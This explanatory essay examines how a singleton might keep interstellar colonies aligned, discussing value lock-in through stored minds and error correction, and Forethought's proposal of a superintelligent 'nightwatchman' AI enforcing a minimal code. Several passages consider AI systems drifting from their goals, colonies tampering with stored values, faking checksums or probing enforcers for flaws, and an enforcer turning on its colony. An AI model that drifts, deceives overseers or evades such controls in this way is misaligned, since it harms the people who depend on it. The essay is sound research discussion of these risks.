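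Hanson also argues that uniformity would slow innovation. When copies adapt to different jobs, what they have learned may not be easy to merge into one mind. A superorganism that kept returning to a single version would be using a good generalist where its competitors used specialists. Hanson concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do now, but he sees no reason to expect one that includes a whole civilization.

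Distance creates difficulties for both Shulman's method and Hanson's cheaper alternative. A colony could reset its officials from its own stored copies, so Shulman's method would not depend on signals from home. But the saved mind would be least prepared for a colony, because its testers never saw the conditions there. The colony could save a new version that had learned about those conditions, but the officials who tested it would also be local and might have drifted in the same way. Hanson's alternative relies on property rights and contracts, which need a court that can act in time. Earth has such courts, but each colony would need its own, and home would have to trust it.

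The LessWrong commenter who expected colonies to share knowledge also thinks a galactic federation could tolerate some drift, including rebels who were too few or too weak to threaten it. In the commenter's view, serious disharmony would be something larger, such as a dispute over which side of the galaxy should launch an intergalactic mission. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for dissent that does not threaten it.

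The objection works if drift is a rare accident that leaves most colonies loyal. But local learning affects every colony, so given enough time, each might change in its own way, leaving no loyal majority. A small group of rebels might also grow. At 2% a year, a population with enough room and resources would multiply about 400 million times in a thousand years. Even one rebel system could be a serious danger if physics allows a weapon that could destroy the surrounding galaxies, which Forethought regards as uncertain.

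### Rule by slow mail

Historians can check part of this argument against empires that depended on sailing ships. Steele's *The English Atlantic, 1675-1740* traces news along the sugar, tobacco and northern shipping routes and then examines the postal services. According to the summary in 49th Shelf's *History Colonial Period (1600-1775)*, Steele found that communication by sea usually met people's legitimate expectations for frequency, speed and safety. More ships, new postal services and newspapers sped up the exchange of news, and the English Atlantic became more integrated politically, economically and socially.

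The colonies grew closer to England for two generations despite the ocean between them. Thirteen of them declared independence in 1776, when the mail was no slower than it had been in 1740, so delay alone cannot explain the break. Unlike colonial Boston, a colony around another star could receive news from home continuously, but the news would be years old, and no technology could speed it up.

In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), the sociologists Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman describe how many East India Company captains disobeyed orders to return to England. The captains stayed in the East and sailed from port to port, trading for their own profit in the company's ships. Erikson and Bearman collected logs, journals, ledgers and letters from 4,572 voyages by the company's English traders between 1601 and 1833, and mapped the voyages season by season to trace how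 a network of trade between ports developed.

The company benefited from this disobedience. Reason's *Mutiny and Bounty* (2006) quotes the study's conclusion that imperfect control "led to long-term gains for the English company". In Scientific American's *Rogue Captains Built First Global Market*, Erikson says the captains gave the company a larger trade network and more goods, and made it better able to respond to changing markets. The company's Dutch rival kept closer control of its agents from a headquarters on Java, but two companies are too few to show how much of the difference between them came from control.

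The captains pursued their own interests when supervision was weak, as the drift argument predicts. Erikson told Columbia Magazine that captains were already trading privately by 1620 and that the company dismissed and fined those it caught. Yet the company did not fall apart, and its trading voyages continued for more than two centuries. It had a hold over its captains because they eventually had to come home. A singleton would lack that hold over settlers around another star, who might never come back.

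The captains already wanted to make money when they left London, and distance only gave them the opportunity. Their voyages can show how agents with private interests behave when nobody is watching, and how a distant employer may mistake useful initiative for disobedience. This evidence applies fairly well to human settlers and to emulations, which would start with human motives. It cannot show that distance would give private interests to an agent designed without any. Such an agent might still acquire them while learning about its new star, but experiments on AI systems would have to test this.

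## The case that values can be locked before departure

The East India Company's captains already had private interests when they left London, and distance let them pursue those interests. Settlers who always shared the founders' goals would be equally free to pursue other interests but would have no reason to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make such settlers possible. They define AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

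The case has three parts. With AGI, people could store a detailed account of almost any set of values without loss. They could then build institutions, staffed by AI systems, that pursue those values competently and faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

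The institution could also spread into space. If its only aim were to outlive the Sun, it could settle a few solar systems a few light-years apart and keep them in touch. If it spread across the Milky Way and into other galaxies, its distant parts would lose contact, but Finnveden and colleagues consider even this "perfectly consistent with lock-in". Each expedition would carry the same values and keep them without hearing from home. Shulman made a similar point in a 2012 essay, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*.

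Proponents of locking values before departure accept the fragmentation argument's claim that the colonies will be too far apart to decide things together, but they deny that the colonies will therefore drift. An order goes out of date on the way to another star because it responds to particular facts, whereas a goal, such as making decisions democratically, can apply to facts that nobody at home has heard of. Much then depends on whether the founders can record the goal in enough detail and whether the record will last.

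### Storing a goal as a mind

Founders who wrote their goals down would leave a lot out. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose writers still influence the world because they could write. Those writers did not record enough of their views for anyone to know what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology.

A stored mind could answer new questions. Suppose the founders ban weapons that could destroy a planet, and a colony later builds an enormous laser to push its ships up to speed. The laser could also burn a planet, but the text of the ban does not mention lasers. The colony could start a fresh copy of someone who helped write the ban from a saved state, explain the laser and why it was built, and get a ruling. The next question would go to another fresh copy, as in Shulman's bureaucracy of emulations.

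The stored mind could be a whole brain emulation of one of the founders, or a new AI that had discussed the goal with them at length, including how it applies to unusual cases. Finnveden and colleagues mainly consider the new AI, which they expect to come first and to give designers more control over its goals. A designer could leave out the self-concern that might set copies of a human against each other.

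Consulting a stored mind about everything would be slow, so colonies would consult it only about new situations and important decisions. Other AI systems would do the daily work and aim to do what the stored mind would recommend. Even if the stored mind survived, those systems might not keep that aim as they learned.

The briefing is a weak point because a stored mind woken after ten thousand years would need to learn a great deal of history before judging anything, and whoever explained that history could influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies, briefing them in different ways, letting some of them advise on how to brief the others, and then having them all discuss the question. If they agreed, the briefing probably did not determine the ruling. If they could not, a cautious colony could choose a safe but not ideal option, such as leaving the laser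 switched off.

Founders could not lock in every goal this way. Some values include the principle that they should not be locked in, and others require ways of making decisions that cannot stay stable for long. But founders could lock in a procedure and leave its results open, for example by guaranteeing that colonies hold elections.

### Settling differences between colonies

Colonies with the same values may still develop different habits and methods. Finnveden and colleagues propose that two colonies that meet again should settle their differences with an algorithm that the founders chose in advance and both colonies have preserved perfectly. They do not specify the algorithm, but one possibility is to use a stored mind. The colonies could exchange records, and each could then start the same saved mind, give it both sets of records in the same order, and accept its ruling.

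An agreed algorithm for settling disputes would greatly reduce the effect of delay. If it always gives the same result for the same inputs, each colony can work out the ruling for itself and know that the other will get the same answer. Two colonies 1,000 light-years apart would need 10,000 years to negotiate through ten successive offers. With the algorithm, each could send its records at once and know the ruling about 1,000 years later.

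The founders would have to choose the rule carefully. If contested stars went to whichever colony reached them first, colonies with identical values might still waste resources on a race. If larger colonies had more say, each would have a reason to grow before they met. A rule based on neither arrival order nor size would avoid these incentives.

The procedure also assumes that both sides still have it and send honest records. A colony whose values had drifted could send false records or ignore the ruling. Agreeing on the procedure in advance can therefore prevent conflict between colonies that remain loyal, but it does little to restrain one that doesn't.

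### Majority voting

Locking values before departure works only if the stored mind survives unchanged. Computers store information as bits, each either 0 or 1, and radiation or a failing component occasionally flips one. The simplest protection is to keep three copies of every bit and compare them regularly. If one copy disagrees with the other two, the computer overwrites it with their value. This fails only if two copies of the same bit flip between checks.

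Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A bit with no backup would flip about a thousand times in a billion checks. Extra copies make a large difference:

1. With three copies, the chance that a particular pair both flip is a millionth of a millionth, or 10^−12. There are three possible pairs, so the vote fails with a probability of about 3 × 10^−12 per check.
2. Over a billion checks, this comes to 3 × 10^−12 × 10^9, or about 0.003.
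3. With five copies, the vote fails only if three flip together. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, and each set of three flips with a probability of 10^−18, so the chance of failure is about 10^−17 per check.
4. Over a billion checks, this comes to 10^−8, or about 1 in 100 million.

At one check a day, a billion checks would take about 2.7 million years, slightly longer than a message takes to get to Andromeda.

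A mind contains far more than one bit, so it needs more copies. Suppose it fills a petabyte, which is 8 million billion bits.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that one bit goes wrong in a billion checks | Wrong bits expected in the whole mind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003 | 24 trillion |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 80 million |
| 7 | about 1 in 30 trillion | 280 |
| 9 | about 1 in 8 billion billion | 0.001 |

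With nine copies of each bit, the chance of even one wrong bit anywhere in the mind would be about 1 in 1,000. Storage errors need not add to the drift that Forethought considers inevitable across a very large number of colonies. A billion galaxies with a million systems each would need a thousand trillion stored minds. With fifteen copies of each bit, the chance of even one wrong bit in any of those minds over a billion checks would be about 1 in 20,000.

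Regular checks stop errors from building up. If the computer checked a tenth as often, each copy would have about ten times as long to flip between checks, and the five-copy system would be about a hundred times more likely to fail over the same period. A probe that shut down completely for a long voyage would lose this protection until it restarted.

### Codes and computation

Engineers can do much better than simple copying by adding extra bits that each depend on many bits of the message, so that any two valid messages differ in many places. If a few bits flip, the receiver picks the valid message closest to the one that arrived, much as a reader who sees "elephznt" knows the writer meant "elephant".

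According to the noisy-channel theorem, every noisy channel has a capacity, which is the most information it can reliably carry per transmitted bit. If the sender stays below the capacity and the message is long enough, some code will make the chance of an error as small as the sender likes. For example, if one bit in ten flips at random, the capacity is about 0.53, so slightly less than two transmitted bits per message bit are enough. Greater reliability would require longer messages, but the ratio would stay about the same, whereas with simple copying the number of copies must keep growing.

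The theorem also applies to storage, since storing a file amounts to sending it to a later reader. It does not show how to construct the codes, but Finnveden and colleagues note that the best codes now come close to the theoretical limit.

Running a mind is harder than storing it because an error early in a computation can spoil every later step. Finnveden and colleagues describe a solution that goes back to work by John von Neumann in 1952. Designers divide the computation into parts and run each part several times on different hardware. The most common output of each part becomes the input to the next. The hardware that selects the most common output can also fail, but designers can arrange it so that such failures are unlikely to affect many units at once.

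This takes relatively little extra hardware because reliability improves much faster than the number of copies grows. In the example above, going from five copies to seven makes a failed vote nearly 300,000 times rarer, so a computation could run nearly 300,000 times longer at the same overall risk with only 40% more hardware. In general, if a computation has *w* operations, the hardware for each must grow in proportion to log(*w*), so the total work grows in proportion to *w* log(*w*). Going from a billion operations to a billion billion only doubles the hardware needed for each.

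These methods need digital information. A computer can restore a bit exactly because the bit can only be 0 or 1, but a dial that has moved slightly could have started anywhere nearby. Finnveden and colleagues do not expect this to be an obstacle, since almost all of today's AI systems use discrete numbers and a digital computer can simulate an analog one as precisely as needed.

### When errors are not independent

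All these calculations multiply the chance of one copy failing by the chance of another failing, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Finnveden and colleagues think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for large events such as a meteor strike, which would destroy every copy inside the computer it hit.

Even a very rare shared cause can matter more than all the random errors. Suppose each check carries a one-in-a-trillion chance that some event corrupts most of the five copies together. Over a billion checks, the chance of failure would be about 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 times the chance from independent errors. Adding more copies in the same place would not help. The event could be a meteor, a manufacturing fault in every chip, or a bug in the program that counts the votes.

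The remedy is to keep copies in many separate places and replace any that an accident destroys. Finnveden and colleagues argue that large accidents are rare and usually easy to notice, so something would have to strike everywhere at about the same time to destroy every copy. In a settled solar system, copies on different planets and moons would share few dangers. Copies around other stars would be safer still, but a colony at Proxima Centauri that asked Earth for a replacement would wait 8.5 years for it.

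Voting offers no protection if the people or machines that maintain the copies change most of them on purpose. The next vote would treat the altered version as correct and overwrite any remaining original copies. Other colonies could ask for a checksum, a short number calculated from a file that almost always changes if the file does. But a disloyal colony would know the right number and could keep sending it. Error correction can protect a goal from accidental changes, but the colony also needs loyal maintainers. Finnveden and colleagues would rely on testing, supervision and frequent resets to keep them loyal.

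### Kowald's deteriorating probes

Each colony would also have to build new machines, and manufacturing errors could accumulate even if the stored information was perfect. In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?* (2015), Axel Kowald, who works on ageing, used this possibility to explain why no alien probe has turned up in the Solar System. He considered probes that land in a new star system, build copies of themselves and send those copies onward.

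He compares the probes to living cells. A cell makes its proteins with tiny machines called ribosomes, which themselves contain proteins made by earlier ribosomes. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation makes a worse one until the process collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a critical level of accuracy, where living cells normally operate, the error rate stabilizes. Probes face the same problem because imperfect machines would cut, weld and assemble the next generation of machines.

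Kowald illustrates the danger with a simple model, in which a probe of generation *n* works at a fraction S(n) of its original quality and takes T(n) years to copy itself:

S(n) = q^n

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

He assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function, so *q* is 0.95, and that a probe can no longer reproduce once its quality falls to 10% (S_d). He sets *k* to 425, so the first replication takes 500 years. The probes travel at 1% of the speed of light between stars 5 light-years apart. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000 years. They never get beyond 225 light-years, a distance that probes without errors would cover in 45,000 years.

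The collapse follows from the model's assumption that quality keeps falling. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to reproduce indefinitely, but he argues that nobody would want to, because the builders would have limited resources and lifespans. Even without ageing, he expects accidents and disease to kill intelligent beings within a few thousand years. He thinks the builders would choose probes that copied themselves quickly over slower, more accurate ones, and would care little about stars that the probes could not reach within the builders' lifetimes.

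Before Kowald's paper, Wiley (2011) responded in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* to the worry that a probe's program might mutate and make it multiply like a cancer. Following a suggestion by the physicist Frank Tipler, he argued that a built-in check could prevent any mutated probe from starting up. He added that computer memory recharges every bit thousands of times a second with almost no uncorrected errors. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

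Wiley's reply works well against mutated programs, but Kowald's probes fail even when their computers' data is intact. Error correction helps with that problem only indirectly, by preserving an exact specification for each part. A probe could measure new parts against the specification and reject the bad ones. Its measuring instruments need not become less accurate with each generation, because it could calibrate them against the light that a particular kind of atom emits, which has the same wavelength at every star.

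Suppose each generation in the model still loses 5% of its function, but inspection and repair then restore a tenth of whatever is missing. Quality would settle at about 69% instead of falling toward zero. Replication would take about 720 years instead of 500, but it would never stop. The figure of a tenth is only illustrative, but the example shows that repair does not have to be perfect to prevent a collapse.

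Kowald's argument about motives may hold for mortal explorers who want quick results, but it is much weaker for a singleton that intends to keep its goals for a billion years. By Ord's figures, even a long delay would put very few galaxies out of its reach, so it could use slow, accurate probes if nobody was racing it.

Better data storage would not solve every problem with the hardware. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist suspects two practical limits will stop self-replicating probes. The probes would have to make every part, including electrical insulation and chip casings, from local raw materials, and their own materials would have to last through voyages of 10,000 years or more. The metallurgist asks whether anyone has worked out the full process even for turning asteroid iron into finished machine parts. Ellery (2025),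 in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is far more optimistic and thinks humanity may develop self-replicating machines before it can travel between the stars.

At half the speed of light, a trip to Proxima Centauri would take 8.5 years and a trip to Andromeda about 5 million, so the durability of materials would matter less on the shorter trip. On either trip, worn-out machinery is more likely to produce a dead colony than a rebellious one. If probes did fail at 225 light-years, the singleton would stay small enough for a message to cross it in 450 years.

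### Whether lock-in is feasible and whether it is likely

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing information and protecting a dominant institution are solid. They are less certain that people could build AI systems that have the intended goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

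They are especially confident that values could stay locked in for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could last that long without changing at all, and one willing to give up growth and new technology could fairly easily keep its values the same. Over billions or trillions of years, it would also have to deal with alien civilizations, the technological progress needed for space travel, and physical events that nobody can yet predict. They think aliens are the most likely of these to disrupt the lock-in.

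Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They think their arguments alone fairly robustly support a lower figure, a probability of at least 20%. They give no separate estimate for colonies that have lost contact, and they don't list loss of contact as a difficulty. That omission makes sense if every colony can preserve its own values. If colonies sometimes need outside correction, the estimates may be too high for a singleton that spreads between galaxies.

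These probabilities are for the chance that well-funded people with AGI could achieve lock-in if they tried. Finnveden and colleagues say much less about whether anyone will. They think it possible that almost nobody would create an institution that its founders could not later change. Values might also become stable without much effort, once people stopped ageing and there were no major technologies left to invent.

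There are some reasons to expect attempts to lock in values. Some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence, and many groups might agree to ban certain weapons permanently. A very rich society could afford the attempt, and it could become more stable gradually without choosing all its values at the start. Even if a civilization had only a 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and a more than 99.99% chance within 10,000.

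Finnveden and colleagues expect disagreement between powerful groups to be a bigger obstacle than cost. But they speculate that AGI might help with this too, because rivals could design AI systems around a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it.

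## The case for sending enforcement with every probe or restricting departure

Rivals negotiating a compromise of this kind could agree on a short list of things that no colony may do, and otherwise let each colony choose its own laws, religion and way of life. Colonies could then diverge in most respects without becoming dangerous to each other. But somebody has to enforce the list, and an enforcer sent from home would arrive years or millions of years after the offence. The founders could avoid this problem by sending an enforcer with every ship, or by letting few ships leave.

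### How a nightwatchman would work

Forethought worked out the first option, sending enforcement with every probe, in a proposal it published on 26 August 2026. The enforcer is a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) that travels with the settlers and enforces a universal code. The code would require colonies to respect property rights and forbid them from destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people against violence, theft and breach of contract.

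Colonies might need this code even if space were defence dominant, meaning that holding a settled system took far fewer resources than conquering or destroying it. A colony that nobody could invade might still waste resources in a race for unclaimed stars or set off a disaster that spread to other galaxies. It might also torture vast numbers of minds, and its defences would keep out anyone who tried to rescue them.

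The scheme has six steps:

1. *Design.* Before anyone leaves, the founders decide how to build the nightwatchman and what its code should contain. Forethought suggests waiting until technology has nearly reached its limits, because the founders would then know which dangers to guard against.
2. *Departure.* Every probe that leaves the Solar System carries a nightwatchman. In principle, slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves could travel without one, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be before it is dangerous.
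3. *Control of the colony.* The nightwatchman keeps enough of an advantage to defeat any challenge. It may have to watch the growth of industry and check every new superintelligent AI, to make sure that the newcomer either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.
4. *Enforcement.* It audits how the colony uses its computers and other resources, and stops anything the code prohibits.
5. *Copying.* It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself on board, or in breach of any rules against racing.
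6. *Updates.* It accepts changes to its code from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote of all the colonies or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts for people who asked it to. In Andromeda, for example, it could inspect Andy's computers and hold him to his bargain with Earl. Forethought also suggests, less firmly, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes to pay for scientific research or defence against aliens.

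It should be easiest for the nightwatchman to stay stronger than the colony at the beginning, when the colony consists of one probe and whatever it has built. This becomes harder once the settlers control the energy of a whole star. The nightwatchman would then have to grow with the colony or limit the colony's growth, and imposing a limit would make the nightwatchman more than a minimal government.

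Updates would be slow. If officials at one edge of the Milky Way counted the votes, ballots from the other edge would take 100,000 years to arrive, and the result would take as long to get back. In the meantime, colonies near the count would live under the new rule while distant ones still followed the old one. Some settlements would eventually pass beyond the reach of any update. Forethought does not expect this to matter much for new dangers, because it thinks scientists will have discovered most of them before expansion into space begins. Changes in moral outlook are harder to anticipate. Updates would also create a security risk, since anyone who took over the authority that issues them could rewrite the code in every colony within range.

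Each nightwatchman would act without waiting for instructions, but the result could still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition because no colony could threaten the order. The proposal also depends on value locking, since the nightwatchman's goals must not change. But the founders would have to lock only a short code into one system per colony, and the colonists could still change their minds about everything else.

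### Earlier versions of the idea

Forethought took the idea of the nightwatchman from a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues. In the scenario, governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement mentions the nightwatchman only in passing, as one way to enforce property rights: it would stop a colony from sending out probes "to seize space resources that belong to others". Forethought added the rules about suffering and the destruction of the universe.

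The idea is older than either document. Forethought credits an EA Forum comment by Avi Parrack and discussions at the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. The post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a version for Earth and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering something similar in 2022. The proposed AI would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, and a consensus of the major powers could change its duties or retire it. Reaching such a consensus could take days on Earth but would take hundreds of thousands of years across a settled galaxy.

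### One failure among a billion colonies

Forethought's near-certainty that some unguarded colony would go badly wrong follows from the number of colonies. If each of N colonies has an independent chance p of going wrong, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose there are a billion colonies and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong. The chance that none goes wrong is 0.999999999 to the billionth power, or about 0.37, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

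| Chance that each colony fails | Failures expected among a billion colonies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

No human institution has come close to a failure rate of one in a billion, so it is reasonable to conclude that at least one colony would almost certainly fail, provided the failures are independent and physically possible. Forethought makes an exception for disasters that could destroy whole galaxies, which the laws of physics may rule out. Cruelty and reckless expansion are certainly possible, and each colony would have its own risk of them.

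The same formula applies to the nightwatchmen. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one. With a thousand trillion settled systems, keeping that number below 0.01 would require each nightwatchman to have less than a one in 100 million billion chance of failing over its working life. Error correction might keep the nightwatchman's files intact that reliably, but it would not fix a flaw in the original design.

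The requirement is in one respect less strict than it looks, because a broken nightwatchman matters only in a colony that would break the code. Suppose one colony in a thousand would commit a serious violation if it could, and one nightwatchman in a billion is unable to stop it. A billion colonies would include a million potential offenders, but the chance that at least one of them had a broken nightwatchman would be about 0.1%.

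That calculation assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. A colony that wanted to break the code would look for weaknesses in its nightwatchman, perhaps for millions of years and with very capable AI systems of its own. If the nightwatchman turned against the colony, it would do harm even if the colonists had no bad intentions. The nightwatchman lowers the risk only if it is much more reliable than the colonies it guards, including when they are trying to defeat it.

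### One design or many

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, any bug in one would be in all of them, and each nightwatchman would already be powerful enough to take over its colony. Designers could reduce this danger by building several kinds that enforce the same code. But more designs would raise the chance that at least one has a serious flaw, and a single rogue system might be enough to cause a disaster. Forethought regards this trade-off as unavoidable.

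Suppose each enforcement design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it fail wherever it is used. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all lose their protection and a 99% chance that none does. If ten independent designs each guard a tenth of the colonies, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, but the chance that all ten are flawed is negligible.

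If one unprotected region could ruin everything, the single design is much safer, with a risk of 1% instead of 9.6%. If the damage stays where it starts, both options have an expected loss of 1% of the colonies, but the ten designs almost rule out losing all of them. The better choice depends on whether physics permits weapons that can destroy distant galaxies, which is a reason to delay departure until physicists know.

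Designers might also put different nightwatchmen in the same colony and let them act only by majority vote. With three independent designs, the chance that at least two have the flaw is about 0.03%, much lower than under either of the other arrangements. *A night-watchman ASI* suggests something similar for Earth, with one system deciding what to do, another checking that the decision is within the rules, and a third carrying it out. It also considers having an American and a Chinese system oversee each other, but leaves open how they would settle disagreements.

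Three designs might still all miss the same danger if their designers shared a false belief about physics. Variety also would not help if the code itself were bad, because every design would enforce it.

### Lock-in, surveillance and freedom

Forethought treats the choice of code as a lock-in event. A long code that is hard to change could block moral progress, and Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government could make its laws permanent. A short code would leave loopholes, and one that is easy to change would be open to abuse. But Forethought argues that the alternatives, such as filling the universe with hedonium or putting a wise AI in charge of every important decision, would lock in far more. A nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in needed to prevent a catastrophe.

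Enforcing even a short code would take a lot of surveillance. The nightwatchman would have to detect anyone building a superweapon, launching a ship or trying to block its surveillance, so it might have to monitor every large industrial site. Forethought accepts that this would make the future worse for people with certain ideas of freedom, self-determination or privacy. It proposes to match the surveillance to the danger, so that some tax evasion could go unpunished but any attempt to destroy the universe should be stopped.

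The rule against suffering would probably be the most intrusive to enforce. Weapons factories and launch sites may be large enough to see from outside, but a computer running suffering minds might look like any other computer, as Andy's did to Earl. The nightwatchman would have to inspect the programs and judge which of them could suffer. Making that judgment for every colony would mean settling one of the hardest questions in philosophy, which is a lot to ask of a minimal government.

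Forethought would not trust any existing government with these powers, because a system for catching terrorists can also find dissidents. Its support for the nightwatchman depends on proof that an AI would enforce only the narrow code, and it says it would probably oppose the idea if such proof turned out to be impossible. It expects that people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits.

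The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off and end the surveillance once settlers have reached every available star system, and preferably once the galaxies have lost contact and disasters can no longer spread between them. Most lives might come after that, so only a small fraction would be lived under surveillance. That fraction would be even smaller if civilization lay dormant for billions of years before using most of its energy.

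Forethought points out that if the nightwatchmen switched off, nobody would be left to prevent astronomical suffering. Colonies in the same galaxy would also still be within reach of each other, so two hostile systems in the Milky Way could fight in 200 billion years as easily as today. The nightwatchmen could safely switch off once galaxies can no longer reach each other only if defence dominance or some other local arrangement kept the peace within each galaxy.

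### Staying close or bringing resources home

A singleton would need fewer nightwatchmen if it settled fewer places. If each colony had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, at least one failure among a billion colonies would be practically certain, but the chance of any failure among a dozen colonies would be 1.2%. There are about a dozen stars within 10 light-years of the Sun, so the founders could settle most of them at that level of risk, but they would give up more than 99.99% of the stars in the galaxy.

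Staying within a few light-years also shortens the delay, but it would still be longer than any that human governments have dealt with. Forethought cites Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. News from Proxima Centauri would take about 17 times as long. By contrast, a signal from Neptune, the outermost planet, takes about four hours.

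A government could instead send machines to collect resources from other stars and bring them back. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* describes missions that could build whatever they needed to extract energy and materials, and perhaps copy themselves to reach more distant stars, but would never found a self-sufficient society. The author offers the idea tentatively and thinks it would appeal most to governments that want power for themselves, since resources in a colony they can't govern add nothing to their power. A government that mainly wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might accept the loss of control and let settlers use the resources where they found them.

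Transport would use up some of what the machines collected, and the loss depends heavily on speed. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the energy in its mass. Accelerating the same hydrogen to half the speed of light takes about 15%, and stopping it could take as much again, so moving the cargo would take over 40 times the energy it could supply as fuel. At 1% of the speed of light, starting and stopping together take only about 0.01%. Even with perfect engines, transport would use all the energy the fuel could supply at roughly 8% of the speed of light. A government could bring fuel home from Proxima Centauri at 1% of light speed in 424 years, but cargo from the far side of the galaxy would take millions of years.

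The machines would have to be advanced enough to build an industry around a star, so they could probably also build weapons or a colony. The government would have to trust them not to, so it would still face the problem of keeping distant agents loyal. A thriving colony could also defend its star better than mining equipment could, as the post concedes. And the plan works only if the home government lasts long enough to receive the cargo.

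### Waiting until the rules are agreed

The founders could delay departure without giving up settlement. By Ord's figures, they would lose almost nothing by waiting a few centuries if nobody else was racing to leave, and the delay would give people time to design a nightwatchman and agree on its code.

They might also hand out space in stages. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the supplement to *AI 2040* considers allocating 10% of the resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a thousand years. The post itself proposes allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first and assigning each further 1,000-light-year shell later, by a competition or civic process still to be chosen. People could then correct the mistakes of one round before the next.

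Under allocation by distance, colonists at the edge of the first shell would be right next to the second. If they moved into it early, Earth would not find out for 1,000 years, so each colony near the boundary would need a local enforcer. The post does not discuss this weakness. A commenter on Forethought's proposal suggests a more cautious version, in which people would practise inside the Solar System, multiplying everyone's resources by ten and studying what went wrong before each further increase. Because these experiments would take place within hours of any help, they could not test what centuries of separation do to a colony.

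Restricting departure would require everyone capable of leaving to agree to wait. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delays may require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies have commercial reasons to press ahead and states fear being dominated in space. It considers early agreements on dividing property and restricting weapons more promising. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company might turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one by seizing unowned resources within the Solar System. A rule about interstellar ships would come too late to prevent that.

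*A night-watchman ASI* proposes an AI that would enforce the waiting period and stop anyone from claiming space too early. If the other major powers had promised England the whole galaxy beyond the Earth in 1700 in exchange for parts of Canada, nobody today would accept the treaty, because the signatories did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving away. A commenter on the post pointed out that if the AI bans war, the powers would still have to agree on a rule about unclaimed space before switching the AI on, because that rule would determine what happens when negotiations fail.

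### Settlement waves that nobody can recall

Founders who let ships leave first and sent nightwatchmen later might never catch up. If the first ships travel at speed v and the pursuers leave t years later at a higher speed u, the pursuers draw level at a distance of

D = uvt / (u − v)

With speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the answer is in light-years. For a head start of 100 years, the distances are:

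| Speed of the first ships | Speed of the pursuers | Distance before they draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.6c | 300 light-years |
| 0.9c | 0.99c | 990 light-years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | about 11,000 light-years |
| 0.99c | 0.99c | never |

Catching up with the first wave would not be enough, because it would have settled colonies along the way, and each could have armed itself and sent out ships of its own. Forethought therefore warns that rogue systems might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that set out too late. The founders could transmit its design by radio, which would overtake any ship, but only a colony willing to obey would build it.

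Separate waves from rival powers would be even harder to bring under one code. Before departure, a handful of governments in the Solar System could exchange proposals within hours and inspect each other's ships. Afterwards, an agreement would need the consent of thousands or millions of colonies, with years between each offer and its answer. A colony that refused could keep expanding while the others negotiated. Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the cosmic commons* that selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave. If so, settlers who stopped to negotiate would probably soon fall behind the frontier.

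Fear of this outcome could also cause it, because a government that expected its rival to launch without any rules would have a reason to launch first. An agreement to wait would therefore need some way to detect secret preparations, and the agreement would have to be in place before either side could build the ships.

### Banning departure

Hanson thinks a strong world government might forbid its people to settle other stars. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a government that, within a few centuries, is managing economic competition, population growth and value drift across the Solar System. Independent colonies could undo all of this, because their populations might explode, their values might change, and their industries might outcompete those at home. Giving colonists an equal part in government would slow every decision, and their independence would lower the status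 of the people in charge. The government would then have to control its colonies tightly or have none, and Hanson expects it would be strongly tempted to have none.

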